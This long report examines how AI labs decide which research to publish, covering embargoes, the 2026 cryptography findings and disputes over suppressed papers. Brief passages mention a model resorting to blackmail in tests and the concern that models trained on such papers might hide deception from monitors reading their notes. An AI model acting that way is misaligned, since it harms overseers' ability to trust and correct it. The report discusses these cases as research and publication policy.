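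The organisers sent 13 papers to ethics review and rejected four on ethical grounds, in a year when they accepted nearly 2,000. For 2021 they recruited 105 ethics reviewers but no longer required a separate statement. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition of revisions.

One of those eight papers described how to identify people by how they play chess, and implied that the method might also identify them by their writing. The researchers added a discussion of ethics, and the conference then published the paper with the method included. Shevlane concludes that the process changed how researchers wrote about risk but did little to stop dangerous techniques from spreading. Even if the conference rejected a paper, its authors could post it online.

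### Company labs and universities

Shevlane's interviews suggest why companies could restrict publishing more easily than conferences or universities. The papers at ICML in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and no one had authority over all of them. A PhD student in Europe pointed out that a company can tell its staff, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". Companies also had lawyers, press officers and policy teams to consider the risks of a release, and internal reviewers who could stop a paper. Outsiders learned that reviewers had this power in 2020, when Google asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper.

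Shevlane judged that company labs had the strongest control over publication in the field. He added that a lab also wants to keep its researchers happy and takes this into account. He studied the field as a whole and had little access to decisions inside any one lab, so his interviews can't show how far a company could restrict publication before its researchers refused or left.

Companies were also producing more of the research. Large American companies contributed to roughly 10% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2000 and 30% in 2019. One academic told Shevlane that around 2016 universities and companies built similar systems, though the companies' were larger. By 2021 companies were doing kinds of research that universities couldn't do at all. Money was only part of the reason. Cameron recalled an engineering head at a North American university explaining that universities spread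 their costs over many papers and could hardly spend millions on something that would yield only one.

When the GPT-3 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2020, a researcher complained that "no academic lab could have won that award for that work". Several interviewees expected companies to build the large models and academics to study them. Academics would depend on whatever access the companies chose to give. A company that withheld a model also no longer had to worry much about a university copying it.

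### From public experiment to company routine

Companies were soon withholding models with much less publicity. In January 2020, Google described a chatbot without releasing the trained model, and explained briefly that it was still working on safety and bias. That year Microsoft also withheld a language model more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Cameron attributed the decision to worries about text generation. Shevlane tried to interview the researchers behind such decisions but couldn't get any of them to talk.

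Some of this caution was entering companies' paper reviews. In March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests disagreed, but one who had recently designed a major lab's review process left keen to look into adding such a check. By 2022, Shevlane had noticed that many large labs were keeping their language models private without publicly explaining why, and he wondered whether a norm was forming.

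In March 2023 OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. It had held back trained models with GPT-2 and GPT-3 but described how it made them. For GPT-4 it also withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, and the details of the training data and method, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The report did include test results and a long discussion of risks. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, which makes tools for exploring data, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in the training set.

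Crootof wanted labs to disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others could judge whether the reasons were credible and labs couldn't use risk as an excuse for secrecy. This approach had worked reasonably well for GPT-2. OpenAI named a specific fear, critics argued about it for nine months, and the company released the model when the fear didn't come true. With GPT-4, OpenAI didn't say which details it was withholding for safety and which for competition, so critics had much less to test. Even if they had shown that the safety concern was unfounded, the commercial one would have remained. OpenAI planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the value of openness, but it set no date for releasing them to the public.

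## How do labs decide today what may be published?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their publication decisions in private, and there is no complete public account of how any of them decides. Outsiders know some of Google's rules because its researchers described them to journalists. Anthropic has published a general principle about which research it shares, and OpenAI has explained a few individual decisions. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with new attacks on cryptography, and how they handled them reveals more about the process than their written policies do.

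### Google DeepMind

Google's researchers used to publish their best ideas, including the transformer in 2017, the design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his researchers that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported the change that May (quoted in Slashdot, 2023). According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google acted partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

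Google was already checking papers for potential abuse. Dean's rule added a commercial condition with no time limit. Read strictly, the rule made a team wait until another department launched a product, so a method that no product used might never be published.

Google merged Dean's Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023. Two years later, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the lab had made publishing even harder. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) for six months, according to Slashdot's extract, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Two people said that researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

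Three former researchers said Google DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions unpublished work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, though the reasons for withholding such papers are in dispute.

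In AISI's comparisons, downloadable models trail closed ones by roughly four to ten months, so a six-month embargo could last for much of the lead that a new idea gives Google. The embargo also stops researchers from posting a preprint early to show when they had an idea, so a team that finishes a paper in January may see a rival publish the same idea in April.

The need to convince several colleagues may hold back more papers than the embargo does. If three people must all agree, and each independently approves four papers out of five, about half the papers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%) would get through. Real reviewers talk to one another and look for the same problems, so they probably agree more often. But each extra person with a veto can only lower a paper's chances, and researchers may stop proposing papers they expect somebody to refuse.

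DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is compatible with what the scientists said, since a team can still publish after waiting six months and making its case several times. Google hasn't explained who decides that a paper is strategic or whether its authors can appeal. It also hasn't said whether DeepMind's leadership reshuffle in August 2026 changed the rules.

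Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for science, called the 2025 rules "the end of an era of openness". She told The Next Web (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025) that DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily now. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. Her company stands to benefit from free research from Google, and AlphaFold may be a poor example, because the embargo covers strategic work on generative AI and a tool for biologists is less useful to companies building rival chatbots. The transformer is a better example, because Google's competitors gained enormously from it, as did everyone else who works on language models.

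### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic said in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It counted work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. But it does publish a good deal of safety research, as papers and as shorter notes on its Alignment Science blog.

This principle is easier to apply to some papers than to others. A paper on detecting deception in a model is clearly safety research, unlike a paper on a cheaper way to train models. But a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to customers. Anthropic hasn't told the public who decides such cases, how long the decision takes, or what researchers can do if they disagree. The principle also gives little guidance on an attack that an AI model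 has discovered, because publishing the attack may not help anyone build a better model.

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and in its GPT-4 report it gave competition as a further reason for withholding details. It still lists new results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory on its website, along with its findings about the break-in at Hugging Face. It also has a separate blog for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. However, OpenAI has no public rules that would let a researcher predict which results it will approve for publication.

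OpenAI also controls what its staff tell outsiders privately. Around the start of October 2026 it dismissed three employees, alleging that they had bypassed its procedures and given confidential information to an outside organisation that evaluates AI safety. The three responded with an open letter, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). Outsiders don't know how a researcher gets permission to share such information or whether anyone can overturn a refusal.

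The table sums up what the public knows about each lab's usual procedure.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Often several members of staff | Not public | Not public |
| Main criterion | Whether a generative AI paper is "strategic" | Whether the work is about safety or capabilities | Safety and competition, going by the GPT-4 report |
| Delay | Six months for strategic papers | No fixed delay announced | No fixed delay announced |
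| Appeal | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| How outsiders know | Staff who spoke to journalists | The company's own essay | The company's charter and reports |

### Two sets of cryptography findings

Much of everyday encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of them. NIST, the US agency that sets technical standards, has therefore chosen replacements, known as post-quantum standards, which governments and companies are slowly adopting.

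In November and December 2026, AI labs had separate findings about older cryptography still in use and about its replacements. Anthropic published its work on the replacements, but both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their findings about the cryptography in use. People confused the two sets of findings because news of them came out within a few days of each other.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
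|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic sent drafts of its papers on the replacements to independent cryptographers and the US government |
| 28 November | The Guardian reported that AI labs were sitting on important cryptography findings |
| 30 November | Anthropic published the papers; The Information reported new limits on cryptography research at OpenAI |
| 2 December | US agencies told organisations to replace older encryption faster, and mentioned discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately |
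| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs, without naming any algorithm |

### OpenAI's limits on research

A lab can try to avoid finding a result it fears would be dangerous. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026), Chen warned in an internal message that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He thought it might do more damage than two recent flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the web. Those flaws had led some organisations to take their websites offline.

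OpenAI reportedly continued its own research on breaking encryption under a strict need-to-know rule, and told other staff not to ask the models cryptography questions or use them for open-ended research of their own. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report or released the message to staff.

Chen's instruction goes further than a rule about publishing. Most pre-publication review begins after a researcher has a result and may have told colleagues about it. Under the instruction, most researchers would never have the result, so the company would have fewer secrets to protect and fewer people who could leak them. A mathematician who only wanted to see what the model could do would also be less likely to accidentally find a way to read other people's bank details.

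If fewer people at OpenAI look for weaknesses in its models, someone outside the company may find them first. Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI has released models that anyone can download, and an outsider who finds a flaw in one can choose whether to report it privately or post it online. OpenAI may also learn less about what its next model can do before customers get it.

It is also hard to predict which mathematics might break cryptography. OpenAI had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic type of logic puzzle. In November, a group of cryptographers noted that new, slightly faster attacks on one family of post-quantum systems already used the refutation, although it wasn't itself an attack on any particular encryption system. A researcher could therefore obey a ban on cryptography questions and still produce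 a theorem that helps somebody else attack encryption.

### Why Anthropic could publish its lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new US standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption is secure because certain questions about the grid are very hard to answer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use "structured" lattices, which contain a repeating pattern that makes encryption faster and keys smaller but also gives attackers something to exploit.

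Anthropic's unreleased models had found a new way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. The best outside account of this finding is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The group had formed days earlier, and several of its members had received Anthropic's drafts.

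A structured lattice of this type consists of *k* blocks, each of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, CIRG gives the attack's running time as n^(O(log n)). This grows much more slowly than an exponential function such as 2^n, so making the blocks larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The attack does not threaten the two standards in practice, because their designers made them stronger by adding blocks and kept the size of each block at 256. The formula also leaves out constants that greatly affect the result. If the exponent were just the base-2 logarithm of *n*, an attack on blocks of 256 would take 256^8 steps, or 2^64. CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are much faster, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

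Defenders could therefore learn from the papers, which were almost useless to attackers. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but have no repeating pattern to exploit. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better ways to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Negative results like this rarely make good conference papers, but they help anyone who has to choose a system.

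Publication also let outsiders check how serious the attack was. Anthropic had said that its method posed no practical threat. CIRG used AI models to help improve the attack, then worked out the cost independently. This gave readers much better grounds for accepting Anthropic's conclusion than Anthropic's word alone.

Publishing still carried some risk. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon and didn't know whether the improvements would make it practical. By publishing, Anthropic probably helped them. But even an improved attack would need a large quantum computer, which gives defenders time to react. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had the work checked for two weeks before releasing it. Anthropic showed this work to outside experts, but it hasn't said it will do so for every hazardous paper.

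### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The companies treated their findings about cryptography in use very differently. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also tightened security around their most capable models. They named no algorithm, and neither they nor the government would say whether the findings weaken the affected systems or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

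Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had publicly told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call the same day, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The companies said they did this research to learn what their models could do before releasing them, and because finding weaknesses early gave defenders time to act. They said less about why they withheld the methods, but defenders could act on the warning without knowing the methods.

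The government's role is less clear. The companies described it as consultation, which suggests they made the final choice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the labs had made an agreement with the White House that committed them to acting responsibly. Nobody has said publicly whether officials could have stopped the companies from publishing or made them publish more. If officials could do either, part of the labs' pre-publication review now takes place outside the labs, and a researcher who disagrees with the outcome may have nobody to appeal to.

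Secrecy can protect the affected systems only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, which suggests that a third capable lab could find them too, and the companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. US federal agencies have until 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

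Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. Suppose a hostile group would take two years on average to find the weaknesses (an invented figure), with the same chance of success each month. The chance that it still hasn't found them is about 75% after seven months, around the end of June 2027, and about 14% after four years. Secrecy would then help an organisation considerably if it moves as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to, but very little if it waits until the federal deadline. The companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which might have helped outsiders make a better estimate but might also have helped attackers judge how hard the search was.

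The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This extends the restriction from their own researchers to their customers. The safeguards may slow criminals, but they could also hinder cryptographers who test systems by attacking them. Commercial models similarly refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in.

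### Criticism of the December disclosure

Johnson called the disclosure "messy and confusing". Because nobody named the affected systems, people online guessed, among other things, that RSA was completely broken and that banks were days from disaster. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures that depend on elliptic-curve mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies didn't say whether their findings affect this mathematics.

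Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief reported that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. In the longer passage that Otto quotes, the threat came from the new advances combined with quantum computing, so the notices conflict less than they seemed to. But few people worried about their savings would have compared the wording of the two notices.

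Even the specialist press misunderstood the NSA's warning. On 2 December Otto linked it to Anthropic's lattice papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI explained only on 5 December that the two were unrelated. The mistake could have done real harm, because the NSA was telling people to move to systems that include the lattice standards, and readers who believed it was worried about those standards had a good reason to delay. The companies could probably have corrected the mistake on the first day at almost no risk, since knowing that the new standards were unaffected would hardly have helped an attacker.

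The companies also struggled to keep the existence of the findings quiet. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes clues that appeared before Anthropic published its papers, including vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers that they had seen the findings. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had guessed that labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells". The employees' posts don't show that anyone leaked a method, but they suggest that a company can keep the details of a discovery secret more easily than its existence.

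The Rupture Brief made the broader criticism that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming "the private holding" of two AI labs and the officials they consult. Outsiders could examine the attack in the lattice papers and judge the danger for themselves, but for the withheld findings they have to trust companies that want to protect their reputations and a government whose agencies may want to use such weaknesses as well as fix them. Publishing the method would let everyone check the findings, but it would also let attackers use it. A lab could instead show the findings to independent cryptographers who agree to keep them confidential.

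Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, defended caution about disclosure but objected to slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. Her argument supports their decision to keep looking for weaknesses and withhold the details, but it is harder to reconcile with Chen's reported instruction, which stopped most of OpenAI's researchers from looking for them.

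CIRG asked labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each, as well as their successful attacks. Anthropic shared some of this about lattices, but neither company has done so for the cryptography in use. They may have had a good reason, because only a few types of public-key encryption are in wide use. If a lab publicly listed those that had survived its attacks, readers could work out which ones hadn't.

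## Is hazard the real reason papers are held back?

Papers are often held back for reasons other than hazard. Staff at Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have accused their employers of blocking or softening research to protect the company. In most of these disputes the company cited poor quality, the responsibilities of a leading company or similar reasons, not a risk that the work would help someone do harm. Those reasons may be sincere, but secrecy is easiest to defend when publishing would endanger the public.

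### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known dispute began in late 2020 over a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models take a lot of energy to train, pick up prejudices from text on the internet, and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand the text they produce. Google already used such models in its search engine. The paper described no attack or new system, so it is hard to see how anyone could have misused it.

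In November Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and told Google that if it refused to tell her, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, gave staff the company's account. He said the team had sent the paper to internal reviewers only a day before the conference deadline, though they needed two weeks, and that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". He thought the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

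Reviewers often make such complaints, but they usually respond to a missing reference by asking for it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed an open letter in Gebru's defence, in which they asked Google to explain the decision and commit to academic freedom.

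### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) also lists the oil industry, China, Israel, insurance, religion, telecoms, and bias in Google's services.

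Some of these subjects can be hazardous. For instance, software that analyses faces can help a government track its opponents. But it is hard to think of a comparable danger in studying insurance, and a study of bias in a Google product is mostly a risk to Google. Google justified the review on an internal page by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Google declined to comment on the report.

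In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively. The draft of one paper, about systems that recommend content, like YouTube's, raised concerns that they could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. In the final version, the researchers wrote that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

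Another paper showed how to make a language model repeat personal details and copyrighted text from its training data. According to Reuters, the researchers cut a discussion of how this might break copyright and privacy law after Google's reviews. Google then published the paper with the attack included. The researchers had tested the attack on GPT-2, which was nearly two years old, so publishing it was fairly safe. Even so, reviewers who were mainly worried about hazard would have been much more concerned about the attack than about the legal discussion.

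### Two papers at DeepMind

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo openly covers "strategic" papers, so nobody disputes that it is partly commercial. The disagreement is about papers the lab reportedly blocked altogether. A current employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat.

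If DeepMind had wanted only to look better than OpenAI, it would have published the ChatGPT paper. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel in which each company publicised the other's flaws. That would still be self-interest, and customers of both companies might have learned something from the quarrel.

A person close to DeepMind disputed the employee's account, saying that DeepMind doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them under a "responsible disclosure policy", another name for coordinated disclosure. DeepMind did this in 2023, after Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, found that they could make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and published the attack. This case shows that the policy has worked, but it predates the 2025 report and doesn't show that DeepMind followed the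 policy with the disputed paper.

Responsible disclosure is a much weaker explanation for holding back the Gemini paper. A comparison of how often two models give dangerous answers might include prompts that an attacker could copy, but the researchers could leave those out and publish the scores.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar dispute over OpenAI's research on the economy. According to eWeek's summary, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), anonymous insiders said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. They thought it preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy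 arm". At least one other member of the team had also left.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for the consequences of its technology.

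OpenAI does have some reason to be cautious. A university economist who predicts that AI will eliminate half of all accounting jobs may get a newspaper article. If OpenAI made the same prediction, students might give up accounting and share prices might fall, and the prediction could still be wrong. But a mistaken report about time saved could also persuade a company to dismiss staff it still needs. If OpenAI's influence is a reason for caution, the company should be as careful with good news as with bad. A former policy researcher at OpenAI has described a different standard, under which it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution. Nobody yet has a solution to large-scale job losses, so this standard would hold back some of the findings that governments most need.

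eWeek also mentions Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, who later ran policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024. It quotes his remark that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The remark sounds more damning alone than it does in Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. There he explained that OpenAI had become so prominent that people reviewed its work from many angles. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted more time for research and more independence.

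Obsolete's *End of an Era* concluded from this that OpenAI had policed his publications too harshly. It recalled reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board because he thought an academic paper she had co-written was too critical of the company's commitment to safety. Altman reportedly objected that criticism from a director could damage OpenAI while US regulators were investigating it, which was plainly a concern about protecting the company. But Toner was a director, not an employee submitting a paper for approval, so her case is weak evidence about how OpenAI reviews research.

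### What labs say about extinction

Some people think labs also play down the worst danger they believe in, that advanced AI could kill everyone. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who helped shape Google DeepMind's public messages after ChatGPT came out, left in late 2025 to campaign for limits on the industry. He told TIME, "I only told half the story." *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that DeepMind employees in London were frustrated with legal limits on what they could say.

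DeepMind has discussed the subject publicly, though. In April 2025 its researchers published a long paper on the safety of AI that matches human abilities, and listed the destruction of humanity among the possible harms. Fortune (2025) reported on the paper and quoted a critic who thought such systems might be impossible to control. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it. A press office can leave a danger out of its optimistic stories while the company's researchers write about it at length. Hunter-Torricke's account covers only those stories and doesn't show that DeepMind blocked any paper.

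A company can also gain by talking about danger. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this as either a terrible mistake or "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over many office jobs, a White House adviser accused the company of trying to frighten the government into favourable regulation. So a lab's willingness to publish frightening claims doesn't prove that it puts the public first.

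### Safety research that stays inside

Labs also leave much of their ordinary safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that summer that most of the safety work there was never published. He mainly meant work on practical problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and people using the models to make weapons. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company published most of its work on extinction and similar risks, but that few people there did such work. The researcher had never met resistance to publishing it, but acknowledged that this might have been luck after a former colleague said they had met resistance on several projects.

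Hazard explains why some papers are held back. Attackers could use a published list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, just as they could use a list of unpatched software flaws. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn from published papers. If a paper describes how researchers caught a model deceiving them by reading its private notes, a later model trained on that paper might leave signs of deception out of its notes.

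Labs probably hold papers back more because the results would help rivals than because they are hazardous. Safety research can help rivals too, since a model that no longer cheats on programming tests is both safer and a better product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became one of the methods that made ChatGPT a commercial success. Similarly, Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars are reluctant to share crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

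Some papers may be held back simply because they take a long time to write. Researchers have to repeat the experiments properly, remove confidential details and go through legal review, and OpenAI staff have said that the company rewards people more for improving a product than for writing a paper. Researchers at Anthropic describe themselves as largely free to publish safety work, but they still ask whether a result is worth the effort. A team may therefore leave a useful result in an internal memo without deciding to hide it.

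Fear of criticism is harder to measure because few companies would admit to it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in some tests, and many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude. Anthropic soon found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A manager at a rival lab could easily have concluded that it was safer not to publish such tests.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much each explanation matters, because outsiders can count only what the labs publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems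 that appear after release, such as bias. The companies may have been avoiding embarrassing subjects, or their researchers may have become more interested in other ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the papers that staff proposed and never released.

### How to tell hazard from self-interest

A lab that withholds a paper because the paper is hazardous should behave differently from one protecting itself, in four ways that outsiders can look for.

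A lab that holds back a paper as hazardous should be able to produce a record, written at the time of the decision, of who might misuse the paper and how. Without one, managers can reject a paper because it is embarrassing and think of a danger later. OpenAI stated its fears about GPT-2 at the start, so critics could test them. It also helps if the people who write the record don't manage the company's image. In 2026 Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose independence. If that team advises on papers, it may find it harder to separate danger from bad publicity.

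The delay should also end when the danger does, for example when users have installed a fix or attackers clearly have the method already. An end date alone isn't enough, since an embargo like DeepMind's ends after six months whether or not anyone is safer. But some flaws have no fix, so a lab may have an honest reason to withhold a paper indefinitely.

A lab that fears an attack has good reason to warn the people who could prevent it, and it can do so privately with little effort and without giving attackers the method. Anthropic and OpenAI warned the US government about their December cryptography findings before the public knew of them, which is good evidence that they took the danger seriously. A lab that tells nobody either isn't very worried or has decided that something else matters more.

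The most informative comparison is between harmless papers that flatter the company and harmless papers that don't. Suppose a lab's staff write 20 of each in a year, and the lab publishes 18 of the flattering papers (90%) and 8 of the unflattering ones (40%). Hazard can't explain that gap, because all 40 papers are harmless. The unflattering papers might be worse, as Dean said of Gebru's, but outside reviewers could check this by reading both sets without knowing which papers the lab had approved.

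Outsiders in this example would see only the 26 published papers, 18 flattering and 8 unflattering. They would see the same thing if the staff had written only those 26 and the lab had published them all. The comparison therefore requires records that only the lab has. Even those records would leave out papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal.

### Two cases compared

Google's handling of research in 2020 and DeepMind's reported decision on the ChatGPT paper come out quite differently.

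| Question | Google in 2020 | DeepMind's ChatGPT paper |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company record a specific danger? | None that anyone has made public; its internal page listed broad ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal issues | Unknown; an employee says the worry was about looking hostile |
| Would the delay end when the danger did? | No sign of this; Google asked Gebru to withdraw her paper or remove the names | Yes, under the policy DeepMind describes; no, if it simply blocked the paper |
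| Did the company warn defenders? | "Stochastic Parrots" described no attack to warn anyone about | Unknown |
| Did harmless, unflattering work suffer too? | Yes, in several papers | Yes, according to one employee's account of the Gemini paper |

The evidence against Google is strong because Reuters saw internal correspondence and could compare drafts with the published papers. Managers asked for a more positive tone, and researchers removed mentions of legal risks from a paper but left in the attack it described. Google may still have had honest doubts about the quality of "Stochastic Parrots", and a company is entitled to ask its lawyers about a paper, but neither reason has much to do with protecting the public from misuse.

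The ChatGPT paper is much harder to judge. It described real vulnerabilities, so DeepMind had a good reason to delay it, and only one unnamed employee claims that DeepMind blocked it for another reason. OpenAI could help settle this by saying whether DeepMind ever told it about the flaws. If DeepMind did, the delay gave OpenAI time to protect its users. If it didn't, those users remained exposed to flaws that a competitor knew about, and DeepMind's disclosure policy can't explain why it kept quiet.

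## Why do lab researchers want to publish?

Lab researchers want to publish partly because papers help them get their next job, and partly because they want recognition or believe that science should be open. A former Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The labour-market evidence supports a milder claim. Papers help computer scientists get hired, but many scientists would stop publishing for higher pay, and some would stop without a raise.

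### What a paper does for a career

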